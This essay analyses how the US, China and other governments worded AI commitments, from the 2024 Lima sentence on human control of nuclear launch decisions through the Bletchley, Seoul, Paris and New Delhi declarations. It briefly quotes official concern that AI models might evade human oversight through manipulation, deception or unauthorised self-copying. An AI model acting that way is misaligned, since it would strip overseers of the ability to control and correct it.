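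Suppose the American account contains points A, B and C, and the Chinese account contains B, C and D. Both governments have publicly stated B and C, and each knows that the other has seen this. For A, they have common knowledge only that Washington has claimed it. Beijing may have agreed to A in the meeting and preferred not to tell its own public. Or Xi may have listened politely, and an American note-taker may have mistaken this for agreement. Planners who were not in the room can't tell which of these happened.

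Even B is weaker than a sentence in a joint text, because each government can later hold to its own version. But parallel readouts are quick to produce and hard to block. In 1985 a quarrel over airline routes nearly stopped Reagan and Gorbachev from issuing their joint statement, which could not have happened if each side had been writing its own.

### The two accounts of Lima

The American and Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting match closely on AI, but on other subjects they sometimes read like reports of two different conversations.

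| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and AI | The leaders "affirmed" a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The leaders "stressed" the same need, in the ministry's English. In Chinese: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 |
| Military AI in general | Both should develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | The same point in almost the same words |
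| Principles for the relationship | A closing list that includes mutual respect and preventing conflict | The same list, under the name "seven-point common understandings" |
| Cyberattacks | Biden raised "deep concerns" about Chinese attacks on American infrastructure | Xi said there was no evidence for such claims |
| Taiwan | Biden opposed unilateral changes by either side | Xi named Taiwan as one of four "red lines" |

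The two accounts match so closely on AI that officials had probably agreed on those phrases in advance. When a reporter suggested as much, Sullivan did not deny it. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he said, referring to the leaders' previous summit, in California in November 2023. He also said that the American readout would state the point as an agreement. But when another reporter asked about Xi's side of the conversation, he left that for the Chinese to characterise, according to the White House transcript. By convention, each government speaks only for its own leader, except on points that both sides have settled.

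Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the American sentence about nuclear weapons, although the foreign ministry did not immediately answer a request for comment. That sentence is therefore a clear case of point B, because both governments have published it and neither can plausibly say that the other invented it.

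The Chinese sentence has an ambiguity that the English lacks. Word for word, it reads "should maintain by-humans-control nuclear-weapon-use *de* decision", where *de* links a description to the noun after it. This can mean "should keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons", as in the ministry's English version, or "should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". The second reading is broader, because humans control the use itself. The ministry's translation shows which reading Beijing wanted foreigners to take, and no Chinese official appears to have relied on the other. Drafters of a joint text in two languages would have had a reason to remove the ambiguity.

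Both versions also use a verb meaning "maintain" (*weichi* in Chinese), which implies that humans already have control, so neither government was promising to change anything.

### How the sentence came about

The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in a working paper for the August 2022 NPT review conference. They promised to maintain human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials then spent two years trying to get China and Russia to say something comparable.

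The Woodside summit looked like a natural occasion for Biden and Xi to pledge not to use AI to control nuclear warheads. China had just joined the Bletchley Declaration, and shortly before the summit the South China Morning Post reported that the two presidents would make this pledge. They agreed instead to hold government talks on AI.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led one delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the other, according to *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* in the World Journal (世界新聞網). *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) lists the topics as the risks of AI technologies, global governance and other matters of mutual concern. Asia Financial reported that the delegations were not believed to have discussed nuclear decisions, although Paul Dean, an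 American official, had publicly asked China and Russia for a matching pledge less than two weeks earlier. There was no second round under Biden.

In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a conference in Seoul. China attended but did not endorse it. In Lima a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since then, and he replied that she would have to ask Beijing.

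China's position may have changed less than it seemed. The Seoul document repeated the 2022 wording, including "informing and executing", whereas the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. A government that wanted AI to help with early warning, or to help carry out a leader's order, could have refused the Seoul text and accepted the Lima one without changing its plans. In Seoul, China would also have been signing a document that others had drafted, whereas in Lima Xi was dealing with one other president as an equal. The published record does not show which consideration mattered more.

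#### Why say it at all

Sullivan explained that "you need to start somewhere". He thought the larger danger was two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". On this account, the sentence mainly showed that the two governments could agree on something about both nuclear weapons and AI. Beijing had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and the brief official talks of November 2023 had stalled. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, about twice the 500 it had estimated in 2023.

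Agreeing on a limit is also easier before anyone wants to cross it. Once a military has built an automated launch system and its commanders rely on it, promising not to use it means giving something up. Neither government had to do that in 2024, so both could agree. But a government that secretly planned to automate its launches could also have agreed, which is the drawback Aumann identified.

As with the planners of 1985, some of the fear also depends on what each side expects of the other. Chinese planners who believed that American software could order a strike within seconds would have more reason to speed up their own response. A statement that humans make that decision can't prove them wrong, but it gives them something to weigh against that belief.

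KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report, noted that China had never made the statement before and that Biden was about to leave office. Xi had little to gain from pleasing a president with two months left, which makes it more likely that the Chinese government was comfortable with the content. But Biden would also not be in office to build on it.

### What "human control" leaves open

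Neither government has published a definition of human control. The phrase appears in one sentence of the White House account, between a general remark on AI safety and another on military AI. A government could use AI at any of several points in a nuclear decision and still claim to have kept its word.

| Where AI comes in | How a government could claim that humans keep control | What the 2022 wording adds |
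|---|---|---|
| *Warning:* software judges whether missiles are on their way | The leader decides whether to respond | Humans must have a role in "informing" the decision |
| *Advice:* software ranks the options and recommends one | The leader can reject the advice | The same |
| *Pre-delegation:* the leader authorises commanders in advance, and software tells them when the conditions hold | A commander is human | Humans must also be involved in judging the conditions |
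| *Automatic retaliation:* a system launches if it detects an attack and loses contact with the leadership | A human chose to switch it on | Humans must be involved in "executing" the decision, which is hard to square with a machine that launches alone |

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alert as a malfunction, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. His judgment was the human control that mattered that night, although he had no authority to launch anything.

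Suppose software replaced him. To use invented numbers, say the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the software never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is still only about 1% (0.000001/0.000101). A leader who understood this would wait for confirmation, but one who saw only the words "attack detected" and had ten minutes to respond might launch. The Lima sentence would hold in both cases, since a human would have decided.

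When software advises a leader, the leader's control depends on having time to question a recommendation and someone to ask. If the software produces three options and the leader approves the first, as everyone in the rehearsals did, it's not clear what the leader has controlled. But human staffs have always narrowed a president's choices too, so anyone proposing a rule against software doing this would need to explain how software differs. One answer is that software is faster, and the hour a staff needs to prepare options gives the leader time for doubt. Another is that a leader can ask a general why he left something out.

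Governments have pre-delegated nuclear decisions without any AI. President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders in the 1950s to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. British prime ministers write letters that submarine commanders are to open if Britain has been destroyed. The Lima sentence does not identify which human should decide, and the Chinese *renlei*, "humankind", is no more specific. An officer who fires because a program indicates that the conditions in his orders have been met would satisfy the sentence in both languages.

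The closest historical example of automatic retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985, the year of the Geneva summit. In most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military command, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker. If a machine replaced that crew, a government could still argue that its leader had made the decision in advance by switching the system on. Most people would probably call this a violation of the Lima sentence, but the sentence's wording is not enough to prove it.

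A government might also prefer its rival to be unsure. If China feared an American strike on its leaders, it might want Washington to think that China would retaliate even if no leader survived. A precise definition of human control would remove that doubt. It would also require each government to describe its secret command system. For these reasons, neither will probably offer a definition soon.

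The United States has committed itself to more than Lima requires. Its 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision. China has not endorsed that promise. The two governments share the Lima sentence, and the only thing it clearly forbids is a machine starting a nuclear war that no human authorised at any stage. Lewis's condition that both sides must draw the same conclusions from a public event is met for that case. For warning, advice and pre-delegation, the two governments could be interpreting the Lima sentence differently.

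### Voting on the question at the United Nations

A year later, UN member states had a chance to make the Lima sentence part of a wider text. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it in December. Among other things, the resolution urged states with nuclear weapons to affirm publicly that their command, control and communications systems would stay under human control and would not on their own start a decision to use the weapons.

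The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. The United States, Britain and France had volunteered a stronger pledge in 2022, similar to one in the text. Neither the United States nor China supported the text, although both had spoken in Lima.

The vote is weak evidence of their views on AI. Governments vote on the whole text of a resolution, and nuclear powers have long objected when the Assembly tells them what to put in their doctrines. They could all reject the resolution and still believe that humans should decide. The refusal has plenty of innocent explanations, so it isn't alarming. The vote does show that neither Washington nor Beijing felt it had to defend the Lima wording wherever it came up. The Geneva sentence gained its authority partly because governments kept repeating it in new settings.

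Washington and Beijing had found it easier to cooperate at the UN on civilian AI. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution, one on safe and trustworthy systems and one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capabilities. The Lima accounts mention both resolutions. Military uses remain harder to agree on. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

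### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and he and Xi met in Busan that October. In 2026 they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI at all three meetings that year, and each time the American and Chinese accounts only partly overlapped.

| Meeting | American claim | Chinese account | What both have said in public |
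|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two governments will start talking about AI and set up a protocol for it | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue | There will be a dialogue |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" will next meet by November | An AI dialogue will next meet in November | The dialogue and its timing |
| Washington, September | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents | The channel |
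| Washington, September | Both sides will say "super intelligence", not "artificial intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" | Washington uses the new term |
| Washington, September | China also wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control" | No shared position on limits |
| Shenzhen, November | No major military operation without a human | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control | At most, that humans should keep some control |

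In May, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, announced the dialogue before Beijing did. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue" (The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the confirmation in English. Both governments had now publicly said that the dialogue would take place. Guo confirmed only that there would be talks. Bessent had also spoken of best practices to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, which the reports of Guo's remarks don't mention.

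#### The September fact sheet

The White House published its account late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry set out an eight-point consensus the next day. The two accounts agree on the dialogue and the channel, except for the name of the technology. These are procedural promises, so other people can see whether the governments keep them, such as by holding a meeting in November, which isn't possible with a belief about nuclear war. On 11 November a Sputnik headline cited the Treasury secretary as saying that the dialogue had begun.

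The channel is less definite than it sounds. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would know the channel existed but would have no basis for expecting the United States to use it. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported that Bessent had days earlier described a notification mechanism as something the United States had "proposed".

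On the Monday before the summit, Bessent said that the body was "going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue", but by Friday's fact sheet the name had changed to the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)).

According to the fact sheet, the leaders agreed to use the new term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, which Beijing neither confirmed nor denied. Asked about it the next day, a ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording" (中方重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法), as 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reported. *Tifa*, translated here as "wording", is the usual Chinese term for a government's official formulation, and the reply attributes this one to the Americans.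 In the English version in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the spokesperson also invited all parties to "seek consensus in light of the latest situation", which suggests that the two leaders had not already reached one.

The ministry went on writing "artificial intelligence". *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, a long essay on the summit by 李, director of the technology and cybersecurity institute at a Beijing think tank, also uses "artificial intelligence" and never the new term. The claim that both sides adopted the new term is therefore an American one. The two governments have common knowledge only that Washington will use the phrase and that Beijing has chosen not to object.

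Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Trump applies "super intelligence" to AI in general. If the channel is for "SI incidents" in one account and "AI incidents" in the other, the two governments could later disagree about whether it covers a harmful program with modest abilities.

The two leaders' accounts of their views on limiting AI have little in common. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also." Xi, standing beside him at the White House, called for AI development to remain 始终受控于人, "always under human control". According to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026), a report from Sputnik's Chinese service (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), Xi said in the talks that people must keep *guankong* over the technology. The word means control in the sense of managing or regulating,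 and is looser than *kongzhi*, the word for control in the Lima sentence. Xi was talking about AI as a whole rather than nuclear weapons, so he was not repeating the Lima sentence, but his remark makes it hard to believe that China's position was simply to leave AI alone.

The same Beijing think-tank director gives a reason to doubt that words alone could slow either side. He describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which the louder the calls to brake, the harder both sides accelerate, because neither will stop first. This is the version of the North and South game in which each side does better by pushing ahead whether or not the other holds back, so a public promise doesn't help unless something else punishes a breach. He proposes a system for reporting incidents and agreed red lines for dangerous conduct. Human control over nuclear launches is easier to agree on, since few leaders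 would want to give up the decision even if their rival did.

#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, has him stating it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
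- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. The first covers every military decision, however small, and assumes that the AI makes it. The second forbids autonomy only in major actions. The third applies only to the start of a major operation, so a human could approve an offensive and leave the rest to machines.

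The first, read strictly, would be hard for the United States to accept. Seven weeks earlier, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve every shot. American officials are more likely to have meant the rule about major operations.

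The first and third versions require only that humans be "involved", which is weaker than having control, since an officer who watches a screen is involved in a launch. Bessent's wording is therefore weaker than the Lima wording, which called for human control, but it applies to major military actions in general rather than only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear use would surely count as a major military action, so his rule covers it, but on that subject it adds nothing to what the two governments had published in 2024. Frudd reports that Bessent listed nuclear weapons as a separate subject of the talks.

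In Xinhua's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is Xi's proposal, and the quoted words include no reply from Trump and no mention of armed forces. Xi's sentence could be read to cover Bessent's rule, because AI that launched an offensive by itself would not be under human control. But Xi could have had runaway civilian systems in mind, so the rule does not follow from the sentence.

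Trump's remarks make a detailed agreement less likely. He told NBC on 19 November that both leaders thought at least some minimal limits were a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). On 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails". The White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for more on the agreement before the newspaper published its report. Reuters, Sputnik and The Epoch Times all took their accounts of the military rule from a single television interview with Bessent.

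In Lima, Sullivan declined to speak for Xi on anything beyond the agreed sentence. Trump and Bessent have spoken for Xi freely, which makes their claims harder to use. Bessent's report that Xi agreed to something is evidence, because he was close to the talks and would be embarrassed if he had invented it and Beijing denied it. But it is weak evidence when Xi has not said the same thing in public. A Chinese officer who read it would learn what Washington would like Beijing to have agreed to, and would still need orders from his own government.

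The 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking shows that separate accounts can do better than this. The two governments announced it in separate documents that matched in substance. Bessent's claim in May also had a matching account once Guo confirmed it. His claim in November could too, if the foreign ministry published, in its own words, a sentence about humans and military decisions.

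Reuters expects Trump and Xi to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July, well before Shenzhen, that American planners had that meeting in mind. Reuters lists trade as the agenda, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce.

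## Many signatories: the Bletchley Declaration of 2023

Washington and Beijing could describe the same meeting differently partly because nobody else took part. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, by contrast, 28 countries and the European Union issued a single text on the dangers of AI. If one of them had later misdescribed it, any of the others could have objected.

### What changes as the list grows

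Publishing a joint declaration matters more when it has many signatories. The Bletchley Declaration had 29 parties, which form 406 pairs. If each pair had exchanged private assurances about AI, each party would still have had to guess what the other pairs had told each other. The published text reached all of them together and showed each one who else had endorsed it.

Having many signatories weakens the wording. Suppose the strongest text each government would accept falls at random on a scale from 0 (an empty text) to 1 (binding limits). A text that everyone signs can be no stronger than the most reluctant government allows. For n governments, that maximum averages 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.33 for two and 0.03 for 29. The scale is invented, and real governments trade one clause for another. Organisers can also leave out the most reluctant government, as the British did for part of the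 Bletchley summit.

Having more signatories also makes it harder to act together on a declaration. In the earlier game, North held back only if it was at least 75% sure that South would too. If restraint worked only when all 28 other parties held back, and North were independently 99% sure of each, it would be just over 75% sure of them all. At 98% each, that falls to 57%. But few of the Bletchley countries build frontier models, so most of them matter more as an audience than as participants.

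Readers also learn less from any one signature when dozens of governments sign. The wording is mild and staying out would attract attention, so governments that doubt the text sign almost as often as those that believe in it.

### Getting China into the room

The British government argued publicly about the guest list before anyone saw the text. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak urging him to reconsider China's invitation, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak answered critics in a speech a week before the summit, saying that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers". *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes the speech and describes the diplomacy around it.

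The compromise was to invite China to only part of the summit. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, welcomed its attendance but said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions meant for "like-minded countries" (Fortune, 2023). An opinion article in the South China Morning Post noted that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a meeting on safety and security risks.

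The summit produced two texts, each backed by a different group. On 1 November all the countries attending, including China, agreed to the declaration. On 2 November leaders representing ten countries and the EU, but not China, issued a separate statement with ten AI companies on testing models for safety (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). The organisers had put the broad description of the danger in the declaration, which rivals could agree to, and kept the practical work for a smaller, friendlier group.

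Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session. Both ranked below the two leaders who had issued the Geneva sentence. Wu presumably needed approval from his superiors to endorse the text, but a government can disregard a vice-minister's endorsement more easily than a national leader's.

The two governments were quarrelling at the time. On 17 October the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. In his speech Wu said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took as a reference to those restrictions. Wu also defended releasing AI models openly, which some in the West were starting to think dangerous.

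It is unclear who asked for which phrase because, unlike the Soviet draft of 1985, no drafts of the declaration are public. Since the countries adopted it on the summit's first day, officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand. Some clauses look like concessions made so that many countries would sign. The countries recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, accepted that policies might differ with "national circumstances", and welcomed help for developing countries. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total.

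### What the countries believed and what they promised

The Declaration's central sentence, on the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", does not use "we". The countries stated the danger as a fact about the most capable models, much as Reagan and Gorbachev had stated that a nuclear war "cannot be won". The countries' claim is much weaker, however, because "cannot be won" rules out victory, while "potential for" harm could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million. They gave no probability or date and did not define "catastrophic".

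The wording on control is weaker again. The countries wrote that "substantial risks may arise" from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An AI system is *aligned* if it does what people intend. The second phrase could refer to a powerful system that escapes its developers and can't be switched off, or to a program that misunderstands an instruction. The declaration doesn't use the terms "loss of control" or "misalignment".

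The sentence on catastrophic harm is also separate from the one on control. The countries called the potential harm "either deliberate or unintentional", which includes accidents but does not single out a system acting against its makers. Governments that feared only terrorists with AI-designed germs and governments that feared AI systems themselves could both accept every word.

| Subject | What the countries stated as true | What they undertook to do |
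|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The most capable models could cause it | Cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" |
| Control | Problems of control may create substantial risks | Nothing beyond that cooperation, though they encouraged developers to be open about their plans |
| Knowledge | Nobody fully understands what the models can do | Support an international network of safety research |
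| Companies | Developers of frontier AI bear a strong responsibility for safety | Build national policies based on risk, which may differ |
| Diplomacy | The risks are international | Keep up a global dialogue |

The strongest verb in the text, "resolve", appears four times, always before a promise to cooperate, talk or support research. No government committed to restricting its own companies or armed forces. In game theory terms, the countries agreed that the danger existed but did not settle which game they were playing. Beijing could accept the risk of catastrophe and still think that China's safest course was to catch up.

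### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments have held three more summits in the series, and the wording on danger changed each time.

| Text | Who endorsed it | United States and China | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | United States only | None | None |
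| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | United States only | "Severe risks" | Systems that "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments and blocs | China only | None | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries and two organisations | Both | None | None |

The leaders in Seoul represented the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley statement on testing. Their statement was bland, though such a small group of friendly governments could have agreed on a strong one. It described how safety, innovation and inclusivity fit together, and its annex covered cooperation between AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

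The ministers' statement a day later is the most precise of the five, although nearly three times as many governments endorsed it. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces both texts. The ministers dropped "catastrophic" but explained what they meant by "severe risks". These included models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making chemical or biological weapons, and models able or inclined to escape human oversight, through "manipulation and deception" or by copying themselves without permission. The ministers acknowledged the "necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous systems, and planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds above which the risk would be severe.

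This doesn't fit the simple model in which every extra signatory weakens the text. The number of governments mattered less than which governments signed and which officials drafted the text. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but are not on the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. Science and technology ministers may also have been more willing than leaders to put technical detail in writing.

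In Paris the positions reversed, with China endorsing the statement and the United States and Britain refusing to. The statement credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with advancing cooperation on safety, and its priorities included open access to AI, jobs and energy use. It did not mention catastrophe and contained none of the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then.

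Britain said it did not sign because the text was too weak. A government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement Britain disagreed with. The government had also signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. An unspoken motive, such as not wanting to stand apart from a new American administration, would fit these facts as well, but there is no proof of one.

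The United States gave no reasons, the Law Gazette noted, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that his government wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS, says that the Americans reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity and diversity. They seem to have objected to the kind of governance the statement called for, whereas Britain had said that it did too little about security.

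Nearly all the Bletchley countries came back for the New Delhi declaration. Only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade. The list includes the United States, China, Britain and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The number of signatories kept changing. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations, while Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site, later gave a total of 91.

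The 2026 declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "resolve", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. One passage sounds like a weaker version of one in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 the countries affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

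Delegates in New Delhi had little left to negotiate. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper dated 10 February, eight days before the summit opened, contains a revised draft that differs from the final text mainly in spelling, grammar and punctuation. EU delegations also received the Paris statement before that summit, on 7 February 2025, with a note that leaders were to adopt it three days later (the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025)). Ridgway and Bessmertnykh could still change the text at dawn in Geneva, but nobody can renegotiate a declaration with 60 delegations in the room, so governments have to be able to say yes or no to a finished document.

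The long list of signatories and the thin text fit the expectation that wording gets weaker as more countries sign, but they also have other explanations. India had made development the theme of its summit, and the American government had changed since Bletchley. A declaration about spreading the benefits of AI was always going to attract more countries than one about catastrophe, so the subject may have determined how many countries signed rather than the reverse.

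### What a missing signature reveals

In the earlier example, refusing to repeat the Geneva sentence cut a rival's confidence from 90% to 47%. That sentence covered one subject, but a summit declaration covers dozens, so a government that fully accepts the danger of AI may still refuse to sign because of a clause on energy or trade.

Suppose a government that believes in the danger would sign a text of this kind 60% of the time, and one that doesn't would sign 50% of the time. Starting again from 90%:

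- if the government signs, confidence that it believes in the danger rises to about 92% (0.54/0.59);
- if it refuses, confidence falls to about 88% (0.36/0.41).

These invented numbers show why the length of a declaration matters as much as the number of signatories. A rival learns little from either a signature or its absence.

China, for example, did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul. Its behaviour that month suggests it still thought AI dangerous. On 6 May, during Xi's visit to Paris, China and France pledged effective measures against AI's "potential and actual risks", according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Eight days later Chinese officials discussed the same risks with the Americans in Geneva. China probably stayed out because of something in the statement or its setting. The ministers had recognised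 a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries, and they met a day after a leaders' session that had issued its text without China. It is unclear which of these, if either, influenced Beijing.

Britain's refusal to sign in Paris is even weaker evidence of what it believed, since it had organised the summit where everyone first put the danger in writing. The American refusal is stronger evidence, but mainly of how the new administration viewed international rules. The Paris text did not include the Bletchley sentence about catastrophic harm, so the United States did not retreat from that sentence by refusing to sign.

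It is still common knowledge that the United States and China endorsed the Bletchley wording in 2023. Britain's official page, updated two days after the Paris summit, still lists all the signatories. But the belief that each government still accepts the wording can fade. Neither Trump nor his officials had endorsed it, and an official in Beijing who read Vance's speech had reason to wonder whether they accepted it. By September 2026, however, the same administration had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would make little sense if it thought that AI could do no serious harm.

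### What followed

The clearest result was a scientific report. In the declaration the countries had made a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks part of their agenda, and at the summit Britain commissioned a report on the evidence, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim edition came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers welcomed it, and the full version followed in January 2025. The second full edition of the report, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, appeared in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit, but that summit's declaration does not mention the report.

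Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, and other countries followed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, the British institute became a "blueprint" for the rest, and the UN planned a scientific panel that would build on the report. The declaration probably helped, but Britain would have founded its institute even without China's signature. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later.

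Allied governments cite the declaration to each other. When Canada and Britain agreed to cooperate on testing, their ministers wrote that the partnership "builds on the Bletchley Declaration" (the Canadian government's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*). Australia described the Paris statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul. These governments would probably have worked together anyway, so the citations mostly show that the text had become a convenient reference.

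The more important test is whether rivals cite the declaration, and there is little evidence that they do. The accounts of the Lima meeting mentioned the two UN resolutions on AI but not Bletchley. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese deputy foreign minister, told a meeting on AI governance in July 2025 that Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced weeks before Bletchley, had provided the "blueprint and direction" (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Governments prefer to quote texts they wrote themselves. This may be the main weakness of a shared declaration with a foreign host's name on it, compared with the Geneva sentence, which both sides could claim.

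China and Britain have nevertheless kept talking. They held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2025, where they agreed to pursue practical cooperation on safe development (Sun, *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development*, 2025), and another on 20 May 2026 (MLex, *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination*, 2026). The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired both, which suggests that Beijing sees AI partly as a security problem. The declaration both countries had signed gave them an obvious starting point, though they could have met without it.

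### A shared acknowledgement or a set of platitudes

Supporters regard the declaration as the first time that rival powers acknowledged the danger together. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it "a landmark agreement". *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) lists the steps that the United States and China took afterwards, including the UN resolutions, the Geneva talks and the agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima. The list does not show that Bletchley led to them. The Lima agreement, in particular, had origins in the nuclear talks among the five powers.

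Critics thought everyone signed the declaration because it contained so little to disagree with. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* described the text as a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Drexel told Time that anyone who saw the United States and China "coming together on AI" was missing the larger picture, because Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China's AI industry.

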